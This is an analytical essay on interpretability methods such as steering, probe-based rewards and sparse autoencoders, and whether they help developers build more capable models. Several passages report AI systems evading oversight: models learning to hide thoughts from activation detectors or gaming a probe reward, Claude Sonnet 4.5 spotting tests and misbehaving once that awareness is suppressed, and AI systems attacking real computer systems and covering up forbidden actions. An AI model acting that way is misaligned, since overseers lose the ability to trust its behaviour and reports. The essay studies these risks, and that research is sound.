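Bhalla and colleagues say that earlier tests of such methods mostly used small, narrow datasets with planted faults. They tried a related form of steering in a full post-training run. In a first check, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the data. One version of this data led the model to mention goblins in about half its answers. Steering, reward shaping, and a prompt that asked for the trait during training each greatly reduced the planted traits.

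Steering worked less well on the real safeguard problem. The team first steered the model on preferred answers, in a direction meant to make it learn refusal more strongly. After training, the refusal vector had less effect on the model, even when the team recomputed it from the trained model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to bypass the intervention because the data pushed it in the opposite direction. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, since it accounted for the data's unwanted effect instead of opposing it.

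General performance falls as a developer changes a model's personality more, so only small changes avoid a large loss. When the team used a persona vector in reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with λ, the strength of the shaping, and benchmark performance fell roughly linearly.

These methods may appeal to competitors mainly because they make more data usable. If a dataset teaches a valuable skill along with a bad habit, a developer who can block the habit doesn't have to throw the data away. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, extends the method to teaching facts. It also looks for side effects on harmless data, which would reduce the benefit.

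### A probe as the reward

Goodfire's most detailed test of intentional design concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. For reinforcement learning, a program can score a sum cheaply, but an essay with dozens of factual claims needs a strong model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, paid for such checks in advance and trained probes to imitate them:

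1. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law and medicine, four times each. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, extracted about five million claims and checked them on the web. It labelled 23% as unsupported.
2. The team trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find where each claim begins and ends, and another to estimate the probability that the claim is false. Given one false claim and one true one, the second probe ranks them correctly 94% of the time.
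3. Gemma reconsidered the unsupported claims and chose to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Gemini graded the attempts, and two more probes learned to predict its grades. Only 15% of Gemma's first corrections fixed the error.
4. During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes an answer, the second probe flags claims that it considers at least 70% likely to be false, and Gemma writes several possible repairs for each.

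The reward for a repair is

reward = readable × specific × probe's estimate that the repair works

An unchanged copy of Gemma gives each of the first two a score of 0 or 1. A clear repair that the probe rates at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, and a vague one gets 0. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so another term pushes the model towards three corrections for every two withdrawals.

A model trained on this reward could raise it by writing better repairs. It could also change its own activations so that the probe misclassifies bad repairs as good. To prevent this, the team ran the probe on a frozen copy of Gemma, whose parameters never change. The copy processes the trained model's text, and the probe reads the copy's activations, so the model can affect its reward only through what it writes. The model might still find strange wording that causes the probe to classify a repair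 incorrectly, which is one reason for the readability check.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Repairs inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs correct or withdraw false claims | 13 |

The trained model alone accounts for only 10 points of the reduction. The rest depcan be attributed to running probes while it answers and choosing the best of 32 repairs for each flagged claim. Untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted repairs achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half the benefit didn't require training on the probes' scores.

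The model's other abilities barely changed, with MMLU falling from 69.2 to 67.2 and the other nine benchmarks moving by a point or less. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on average, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't avoid errors by saying less. Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons.

The probes also beat a simple alternative, in which Gemma grades its own repairs from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 repairs, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its repairs that its written grades don't reflect. The main results don't compare the probes with an ordinary reward model trained on Gemini's grades, which would be a harder test. Gemini also both labelled the training data and judged the outcome, so some of the measured gain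 could reflect Gemini's mistakes, although the team checked samples by hand.

Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. A rival would still have to pay for the original labels but could then train on them many times. Prasad and colleagues published the probe designs, the threshold and the reward, so a competent team could rebuild the system for its own model.

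### Removing memorised text

Goodfire has also tried to change what a model knows after training. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that a model uses to recite its training data. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes.

The method splits a table of weights into components. Each component responds to one direction j in the layer's input and writes to one direction i in its output. Its average curvature is approximately

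curvature = λ_i × μ_j

where μ_j measures how strongly typical activations point in the input direction, and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. The team estimated both from about 20 million tokens.

A component that helps recite one passage matters a lot for that passage and hardly at all for other text, so its average curvature is low. Components that support widely used skills matter for many texts, so their average curvature is high. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, the team kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

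The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. The rate for famous quotations fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% for an existing method that learns from examples of memorised text. The edit's effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
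| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74 |

In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones, and its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

The edit improved a few logic scores, but these gains don't justify the losses for a general-purpose model. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and the edited weight tables are as large as before, so the model takes just as much compute to run. Merullo and colleagues wonder whether developers could train smaller models that specialise in reasoning, but they didn't test this. The curvature analysis also adds little in the 7B model. A standard way of simplifying weight tables, which needs no data, cut recitation to 3.0% and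 17.5% with slightly better perplexity than the curvature-based edit.

The edit gave a clearer benefit in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The same kind of model trained on correct labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered part of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

### When a repaired fault is a capability gain

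These methods would hardly change a model's score on the measure of general ability used in *Safetywashing*. The hallucination training left benchmark scores almost unchanged, and the safeguard experiments preserved a gain that DPO had produced. A competitor who adopted these methods would not get a model that solves harder problems.

To a paying customer, removing a fault may make a model more capable if the fault had ruled out a task or required someone to check the work. In the hallucination study, about 15 of the 65 claims in each of Gemma's answers were unsupported, and a 58% reduction would leave about six. A law firm would still need to check every answer, so it would save some editing but couldn't use the model for anything new. If the same method left one false claim in every hundred answers, the firm might stop checking most answers, and the fix would be worth more to it than several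 points on a benchmark.

The flags could be useful before the repairs are that good, because a reviewer can use them to find false claims faster. In the full system, about 85% of the flagged claims were false, but the probes missed 44% of the false claims, so a reviewer would still have to check the unflagged ones.

Better control can also raise capability indirectly. DPO on Dolci made models more accurate and less prone to needless refusals, but it weakened their safeguards. A cautious developer might have rejected that data. Reward shaping could let the developer use it and keep much of the accuracy, with a model that refuses more harmful requests than it would without the shaping. The benefit depends on whether developers actually give up accuracy for safety, and on whether simpler filtering would have been enough.

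### The dispute over training on interpretability

Goodfire's plans set off an argument on AI safety forums in 2026. Critics mainly feared losing a way to check models. If developers penalise bad thoughts detected in a model's activations, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Splitting gradients into features doesn't reassure these critics, because nobody can interpret every feature and training pressure would shift to the ones nobody understands. One critic also defended the slow cycle of training, testing and retraining that Goodfire wants to replace. That cycle doesn't directly push a model's internals to look good, so they are more trustworthy as evidence.

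McGrath agrees that naive versions fail in this way, but argues that the details matter. After the hallucination training, the reward probes worked about as well for choosing repairs when they used the trained model's own activations as when they used the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, one model of 12 billion parameters and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues say further training might change the result. In the steering experiment, the refusal vector lost part of its effect on the trained model, which gives the critics some support. Both results come from Goodfire.

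McGrath also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training requires tools that use little compute, while a final check can use slower, more thorough ones. But McGrath notes that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to evade the training tools might also evade the testing ones.

One participant outside Goodfire was open to the idea, pointing out that human compassion seems to work through a similar link. People care about a friend's suffering even when they only believe it is happening, and this concern usually lasts a lifetime. On this view, some ways of connecting a reward to internal beliefs could be safe, but researchers would first need a theory of which ones are.

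The other disagreement was about who would use the techniques. Critics expected them to benefit mainly frontier training, because that is where the money is. They thought a leading AI company could add interpretability rewards to its ordinary post-training, or buy Goodfire. Several such companies say openly that they are trying to build self-improving AI, which the critics consider dangerous.

McGrath called those companies terrible customers because there are few of them and each would want exclusive rights. A deal would therefore have to be enormous, which would give the company every reason to build the technique itself. McGrath also expected the best methods to require major changes to a customer's training system, and Goodfire could hardly make those changes without revealing how the methods work. Other defenders described training on interpretability as one of several research directions,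 and said the customer projects they knew of didn't involve it. Much of Goodfire's interest is in specialised scientific models, such as one that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports in the interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that McGrath and co-founder Dan Balsam consider the techniques immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

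The published experiments support the critics' view that a large developer could easily adopt these methods. Prasad and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning, and Bhalla and colleagues found that changing the data or the reward disrupts existing training systems least. The defenders have the better case so far about the size of the payoff, because nobody has shown a gain in general ability and the largest model tested has 70 billion parameters.

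McGrath promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, but declined to rule out selling to the leading AI companies. McGrath said Goodfire might reasonably sell them, for example, ways to reduce hallucinations and to control what a model learns from preference data, which could bring a small, limited gain in capability. Goodfire has since published detailed methods for both.

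## Steering as a product feature and a way to raise performance

Unlike Goodfire's training methods, which change a model permanently, steering changes it only while it runs, so a company can let customers decide how concise or playful a model should be. Several companies have built such controls, but the best-known ones have closed or launched only as previews. Prompting can do most of the same things with less harm to the rest of a model's behaviour. Steering has raised scores in a few experiments. In the most striking one, steering gave models about three quarters of the benefit of reasoning training, but only with help from models that had already had that training.

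### From a direction to a slider

To sell steering, a company has to find a direction for whatever the customer wants, choose how strongly to add it, and add it at each token the model generates. Goodfire's Auto Steer tool automated the first two steps. According to the forum post *Mind the Coherence Gap*, the user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples that do and don't fit it. The tool then finds a short list of SAE features that separate the examples and tunes a value for each to apply while the model writes.

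Choosing how strongly to steer is harder than it looks. Suppose a company wants a model's stories to mention hair more often. At one point in a story, the model scores possible next words, giving 5 to "a", 4 to "long" and 1 to "hair". Each unit of steering adds 1 to the score for "hair". The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Strength | "a" | "long" | "hair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
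| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 98% |

If the scores were the same at every position, a strength of 2 would produce "hair" at least once in a 20-token sentence about 85% of the time. At a strength of 8, the model would write almost nothing but "hair", because steering keeps raising the word's score after it has appeared. Real steering is more complicated because it also changes what later layers compute.

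*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2. When steered with a hair feature at a suitable strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it repeated "hair" until it reached its token limit.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering features of Claude 3 Sonnet could reduce social bias. The *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes a "sweet spot" of steering strengths between −5 and 5, where steering didn't significantly lower accuracy on medical questions. The range was similar for most of the 29 features tested, and for MMLU.

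### What companies have offered

Steering became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic kept this playful research demo, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours.

Goodfire tried to turn steering into a business with Ember, an online interface for steering Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B that it opened around the end of 2024. Besides Auto Steer, Ember could turn up a model's refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. Developers could also build classifiers from features, and Goodfire reported 75% accuracy at judging the sentiment of financial text using three features. It named the Japanese company Rakuten and the AI testing groups Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users.

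Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a post from November 2024, argues against relying on prompts. A slider can set conciseness to any level, while a prompt tends to switch it on or off. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few numbers for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire conceded that steering can't teach a model new facts. It had also noticed that customers preferred to tweak prompts and move quickly to newer models rather than invest in fine-tuning. Goodfire counted this in steering's favour, but it also counts against steering, because each upgrade would require a new SAE, whereas a prompt usually still works on the next model.

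In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to that post saying it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Its current product is Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents as a platform for understanding and debugging a customer's own model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Silico costs enterprises $1,000 per seat per month, and Goodfire's research projects for individual clients can cost more than a million dollars. Goodfire evidently thinks developers will pay more for research help than for steering controls.

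The best-documented customer use of Goodfire's tools is Rakuten's detection of personal data in several languages, which AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes. This isn't steering, because it requires reading a model's activations rather than changing them.

Guide Labs, another startup, built human-readable concepts into its Steerling-8B model during training instead of looking for them afterwards. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining these concepts while the model runs. In June 2026 the company put the model into Clarity, a chatbot with a steering button, and offered it as an invitation-only research preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) gives the example of asking about African fauna and amplifying the concept "Marine Sea Life" to get more about fish. Plant and Guo admit that rewording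 the prompt can often do this. They see more value in suppressing concepts, because a prompt that tells a model to avoid something is less reliable.

Plant and Guo's example of suppression is less convincing. Clarity described a computer scientist as a man, but its description became gender-neutral after they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". They conclude that people can trust the chatbot more in hiring. But the change may only have removed gendered words from the answer, and a single description does not show how the model would rank candidates. The launch post names no customers.

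People who only want to experiment can use Neuronpedia, a public website where they can upload their own steering vectors and compare steered and unsteered answers. A company selling steering sliders for open-weight models therefore has to offer more than the sliders themselves.

The most popular chatbots have no steering panel. The blogger Sean Goedecke plausibly suggests this is because a large AI company that wants different behaviour trains the model instead, while ordinary customers lack the access to activations that steering requires. That leaves steering to people who work with open weights but can't afford much training.

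### Explanations as a selling point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability to make money in another way. In a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled that Anthropic's early investment in the field had little or no commercial value. But by April 2025, he was writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would be "trying to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions. He gave the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations and so keeps opaque models out.

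In the next sentence, Anthropic's CEO urges competitors who dislike this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. The passage is partly meant to recruit people to the field, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic expected to earn. Still, he treats interpretability as a possible source of commercial advantage.

Some later products offer explanations as a feature. Clarity lists the concepts behind each chunk of its answer, along with the most similar passages in its training data. Simplify's *Guide Labs*, a company profile on a jobs site, reports that Guide Labs has lending in mind, where a model should weigh an applicant's finances and ignore race. A lender would need evidence that the listed concepts actually determined the decision, which a list of plausible labels doesn't provide. If a company could supply that evidence, it could enter markets now closed to language models,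 and that would count as a capability gain even if its model were no smarter.

### AxBench and the cheap alternatives

Steering has to compete with prompts as a way to change behaviour, and prompts take almost no effort to write. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts taken from the labels of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. The task was to make a Gemma 2 model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, methods that learn from examples could use 72 answers that contained it, and some also used 72 that didn't.

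A judge model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for addressing the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is zero if any part is zero, so an answer that only repeats the word "hair" scores zero, however clearly it expresses the concept. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. For each concept, the researchers used five of ten instructions to choose each method's strength and the other five to measure the score.

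| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added weight tables) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a single trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

These scores are for layer 20 of each model, and the ranking at the other layers was similar. Prompting scored almost 50% higher in the larger model, which is better at following instructions, while SAE steering scored hardly any higher. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think that steering would catch up in the far larger models that companies sell today. For every steering method, answers also became less relevant as steering strength increased.

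### Choosing better features

Researchers soon argued that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. Its labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may have little to do with what the feature makes a model write. Arad and colleagues found that few features both respond to a concept and make the model write about it. For example, a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength.

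Their remedy is to test each feature quickly by amplifying it while the model reads "In my experience," and checking whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. Keeping only the features that passed raised the SAE score on the 9B model to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31.

This is presented in the paper as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain did not come from feature selection. Repeating the AxBench setup without filtering gave scores of 0.293 and 0.387, compared with the original 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering then multiplied the score by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. It also removed concepts whose features failed the test, so the higher average does not help a customer who wants one of those concepts. The scores for prompting and LoRA, by contrast, cover all 500 concepts.

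In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead replaced the feature labels with tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead of SAE steering. They call steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

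Using several features at once doesn't reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found no existing selection method whose results kept improving as it added more of its top-ranked features. Better selection has closed most of the gap between SAEs and LoRA, at least for the concepts that remain after selection. But about 60% to 65% of the gap between SAEs and prompting remains on the 9B model, depending on the layer.

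### Steering that imitates a prompt

Two researchers at Nokia Bell Labs got past prompting by copying it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method calculates a strength for each token:

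h' = h + α × ReLU(w·h + b) × d

Training adjusts w, b and d to make the steered activations match the prompted ones. When w·h + b is negative for the activation h at a token, the method doesn't steer the model at that token. The best version steers at every layer. It scored 0.871 on AxBench's smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, beating prompting on both, but relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model.

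Heyman and Vandeputte also combined steering with prompting on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about an answer's format, such as dividing it into sections. Their result is the most direct evidence here that steering can improve performance at something customers want.

| Model | Accuracy with prompt (%) | Accuracy with prompt and steering (%) | Coherence with prompt | Coherence with both |
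|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The gains are large, but they require training a separate intervention for each type of instruction, and the IFEval comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The best model gained the least, and today's leading models probably have even less to gain on a test like this.

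AxBench doesn't measure how steering affects a model's other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than the best prompting method also had worse side effects overall. The next table covers 50 concepts on the 2B model, with concept expression and relevance each scored from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

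| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Improvement kept in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92 |
| Nokia's all-layer steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46 |

Nokia's method suits someone who wants a concept in nearly every answer and doesn't mind if some answers go off topic, but few businesses want that. Goodfire's own tool, Auto Steer, had a similar problem. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared it with prompts on 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, and found that steering lowered performance substantially even when it produced the requested behaviour.

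Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept. When they reversed the steering direction, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, so the particular concept mattered. Developers could perhaps use this to make models slightly more capable, but they would have to find out which concepts help with which tasks.

### Steering a base model to reason

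The strongest claim for steering concerns reasoning. Companies turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a "thinking" model that works through problems at length. Some use reinforcement learning, while others fine-tune the base model on solutions written by a stronger model, which is called distillation. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of the improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model:

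1. They train a tiny SAE on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its solutions. It has only 5 to 15 features, and a language model names the kind of reasoning step each one represents. Checking a result and backtracking are typical steps.
2. They run the thinking model's solutions through the base model and find the tokens where the two models would have written something different. For each kind of step, they train a vector that pushes the base model towards the thinking model's choice. A small network sets the strength.
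3. To solve a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the SAE identifies the kind of step from the thinking model's activations, and the base model writes the token with the matching vector added.

Venhoff and colleagues measure success as the share of the gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

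If a base model solved 40% of a set of problems and the thinking model 80%, recovering 76% of the gap would mean solving about 70%.

Across three sets of maths problems, steering recovered roughly 76% of the gap for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, steering recovered an average of 11%, with essentially nothing for the two smallest and about 15% to 20% for the 14B and 32B models. It recovered about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

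The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Steering did not work for the distilled models, even though they went through the same procedure, which suggests that training vectors at the points of disagreement is not enough by itself. The SAEs are unusually stable. When the team retrained one five times from different random starts, 93% of the features matched on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs.

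It is less clear whether the vectors trigger reasoning steps or only the words that usually introduce them. A "backtracking" vector might work mainly by making the model write "wait", and the base model then continues as text normally does after that word. If so, inserting "wait" at the same points should help about as much as the vector, and the vector should help less when the model introduces the same step with other words.

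For a competitor, the larger obstacle is that the method needs the thinking model at every token, both to detect where the two models differ and to choose the vector. A company that has the thinking model can use it alone, which takes less compute than running both. The vectors are also trained on the thinking model's solutions, so the procedure is partly a very small form of fine-tuning.

The result helps explain why Alibaba's attempt to steer models towards correct answers failed. Pushing a model in the right general direction doesn't determine when it should check a result or start again. Venhoff and colleagues supplied that timing, but they took it from a model that could already reason. If a base model could work out the timing itself, steering would become an inexpensive way to add reasoning, and a developer might skip some of the reinforcement learning that now teaches it.

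## How much capability the tools have added so far

As with the other routes, researchers measured real gains from steering, but most were narrow, shrank in larger models or depended on something a competitor would need to have already. Sceptics can add that the teams with the most experience of these tools have compared them with simple alternatives and then moved on to other work, and that clever designs usually lose their advantage as models grow. After years of publications, few large models have clearly gained any ability from a safety team's interpretability research, and the best example is still the short convolution that came through H3. On this view, a developer that publishes such research barely helps its rivals.

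### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that used to be hard. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on a practical task, recognising prompts in which a user wants help doing harm, and published the results in March 2025.

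Their classifiers read the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They were trained on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A classifier that looked for dangerous words would get some of the harmless prompts wrong, because they quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

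On the harder test, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe. The team had expected them to do well, because a classifier limited to a few readable features should have less room to pick up accidental quirks of its training prompts than a probe that uses every number in the activation. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe ranked them correctly about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

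Information lost in the SAE's reconstructions explains part of this. A linear probe trained on those reconstructions instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They then removed such differences. This helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

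A separate group, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), reached similar conclusions across many datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they tested SAE classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. They could also find dataset faults without an SAE, for instance by reading the texts that triggered a linear probe's strongest responses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared once the team had searched hard for a good alternative. AxBench had found the same for steering.

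DeepMind's experiment concerns one safety task and one nine-billion-parameter model, so it bears on capability only indirectly. Smith and colleagues say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. They worried more about how few positive results the field had produced, given how much effort it had made. The linear probe performed best, but this gives competitors little they lacked, because linear classifiers are far older than language models and any competent team can train one on its own model in minutes. The negative result may be more useful to them, since it could save them from training SAEs for the same purpose.

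### Two teams change course

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team no longer mainly aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a concrete safety problem, finds a task on current models that can stand in for that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

The main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, but it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the field had spent years developing.

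Nanda and colleagues also think they measured progress badly in 2024, when they judged SAEs by how accurately a few features could rebuild an activation. That accuracy was a poor guide to what the features were good for. The remaining error shows no sign of going away, and papers often made it look small. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that papers usually reported it on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes the gains from far more training.

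Another of the team's reasons is that most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models that work as agents and reason at length. This reason matters more for competition because developers have made much of their recent progress with these models. The tools are therefore weakest on the models a rival would most want help with.

Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. During 2026 it moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think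 and generalise.

Lindsey attributes the change mostly to a growing need. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

Anthropic's update is weak evidence that its earlier research was of little use, because a team can move people to urgent work and still believe in what they were doing before. DeepMind's change is better evidence because it followed tests in which the tools did worse than other methods. But both teams were asking whether the tools helped with safety, and neither reported trying to make a model more capable.

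The shift could change how much this research helps rivals build more capable models. One participant in the forum thread about H3 argued that exploratory research mostly helps capability, because there are more easy capability gains to stumble on and more people looking for them. The participant expected research aimed at a model's values to help safety more. If that is right, rivals will get less from the two teams' newer work than from Anthropic's early papers on circuits. Another participant replied that exploratory research is more likely to solve problems that nobody knew about. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement wrote that people can almost never say in advance how the most important discoveries will pay off. That also applies to capability gains, since nobody writing about induction heads in early 2022 had announced a plan for faster recurrent models.

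### The scaling objection

Another argument for small gains applies to interpretability tools in general. Researchers have often improved an AI system by building in their own understanding of a task, only for a simpler system with more data and computing power to overtake it. AI researchers call this the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. A commenter in the H3 thread thought the lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks.

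A plausible reason for the pattern is that extra structure gives a small model something it doesn't have enough data to learn. A larger model can learn the same thing itself, perhaps in a better form, and then the structure adds nothing or makes the model worse. Some of the results on SAEs are consistent with this. For example, the Tsinghua method for choosing and ordering maths problems helped the larger of its two models less.

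When asked for exceptions, people in the thread named attention, residual connections, better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation. Nearly every large language model has all four. None of them came out of interpretability research, which supports the sceptics. But the list also shows that the structure that lasts helps information reach the layers that use it, or keeps training stable, rather than building in knowledge of language. Both functions become more important as networks get deeper.

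The short convolution and the gate that Alibaba's Qwen team added to attention are also among these exceptions. The bitter lesson is thus a good reason to doubt methods that impose human concepts on a model, but a much weaker reason to doubt findings about where a network wastes computation or why its training becomes unstable.

### Weak for capability and weak for safety

If the tools are too weak to help rivals, they may also be too weak to make AI safe. One critic in the H3 thread observed that interpretability research had produced as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capability, and that more published work used it for capability than for alignment. A developer who defends publication by citing the tools' poor record in improving capability therefore weakens the case for doing the research. Others in the thread accepted the comparison but concluded that anyone who doubts interpretability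 will help with alignment should also doubt the fears about capability.

The symmetry isn't complete, because the tools face more competition in capabilities work than on some safety problems. A capability method has to beat everything else that thousands of engineers are trying, including more data, better data and ordinary reinforcement learning. Nanda and colleagues chose the example of Sonnet 4.5 partly because the alternatives were poor. Developers can usually fix a behaviour with fine-tuning or better data, but it is very hard to write tests so realistic that a capable model never suspects them. A crude steering vector was therefore useful, but it would hardly help a rival build a stronger model.

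This difference may shrink if the tools improve. Amodei notes that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Tools that could set those limits would open new markets, and reliable explanations could do the same in lending.

### Gains that outsiders cannot see

The public record omits what developers keep private, and a company that uses a rival's paper to improve its model has no reason to disclose that.

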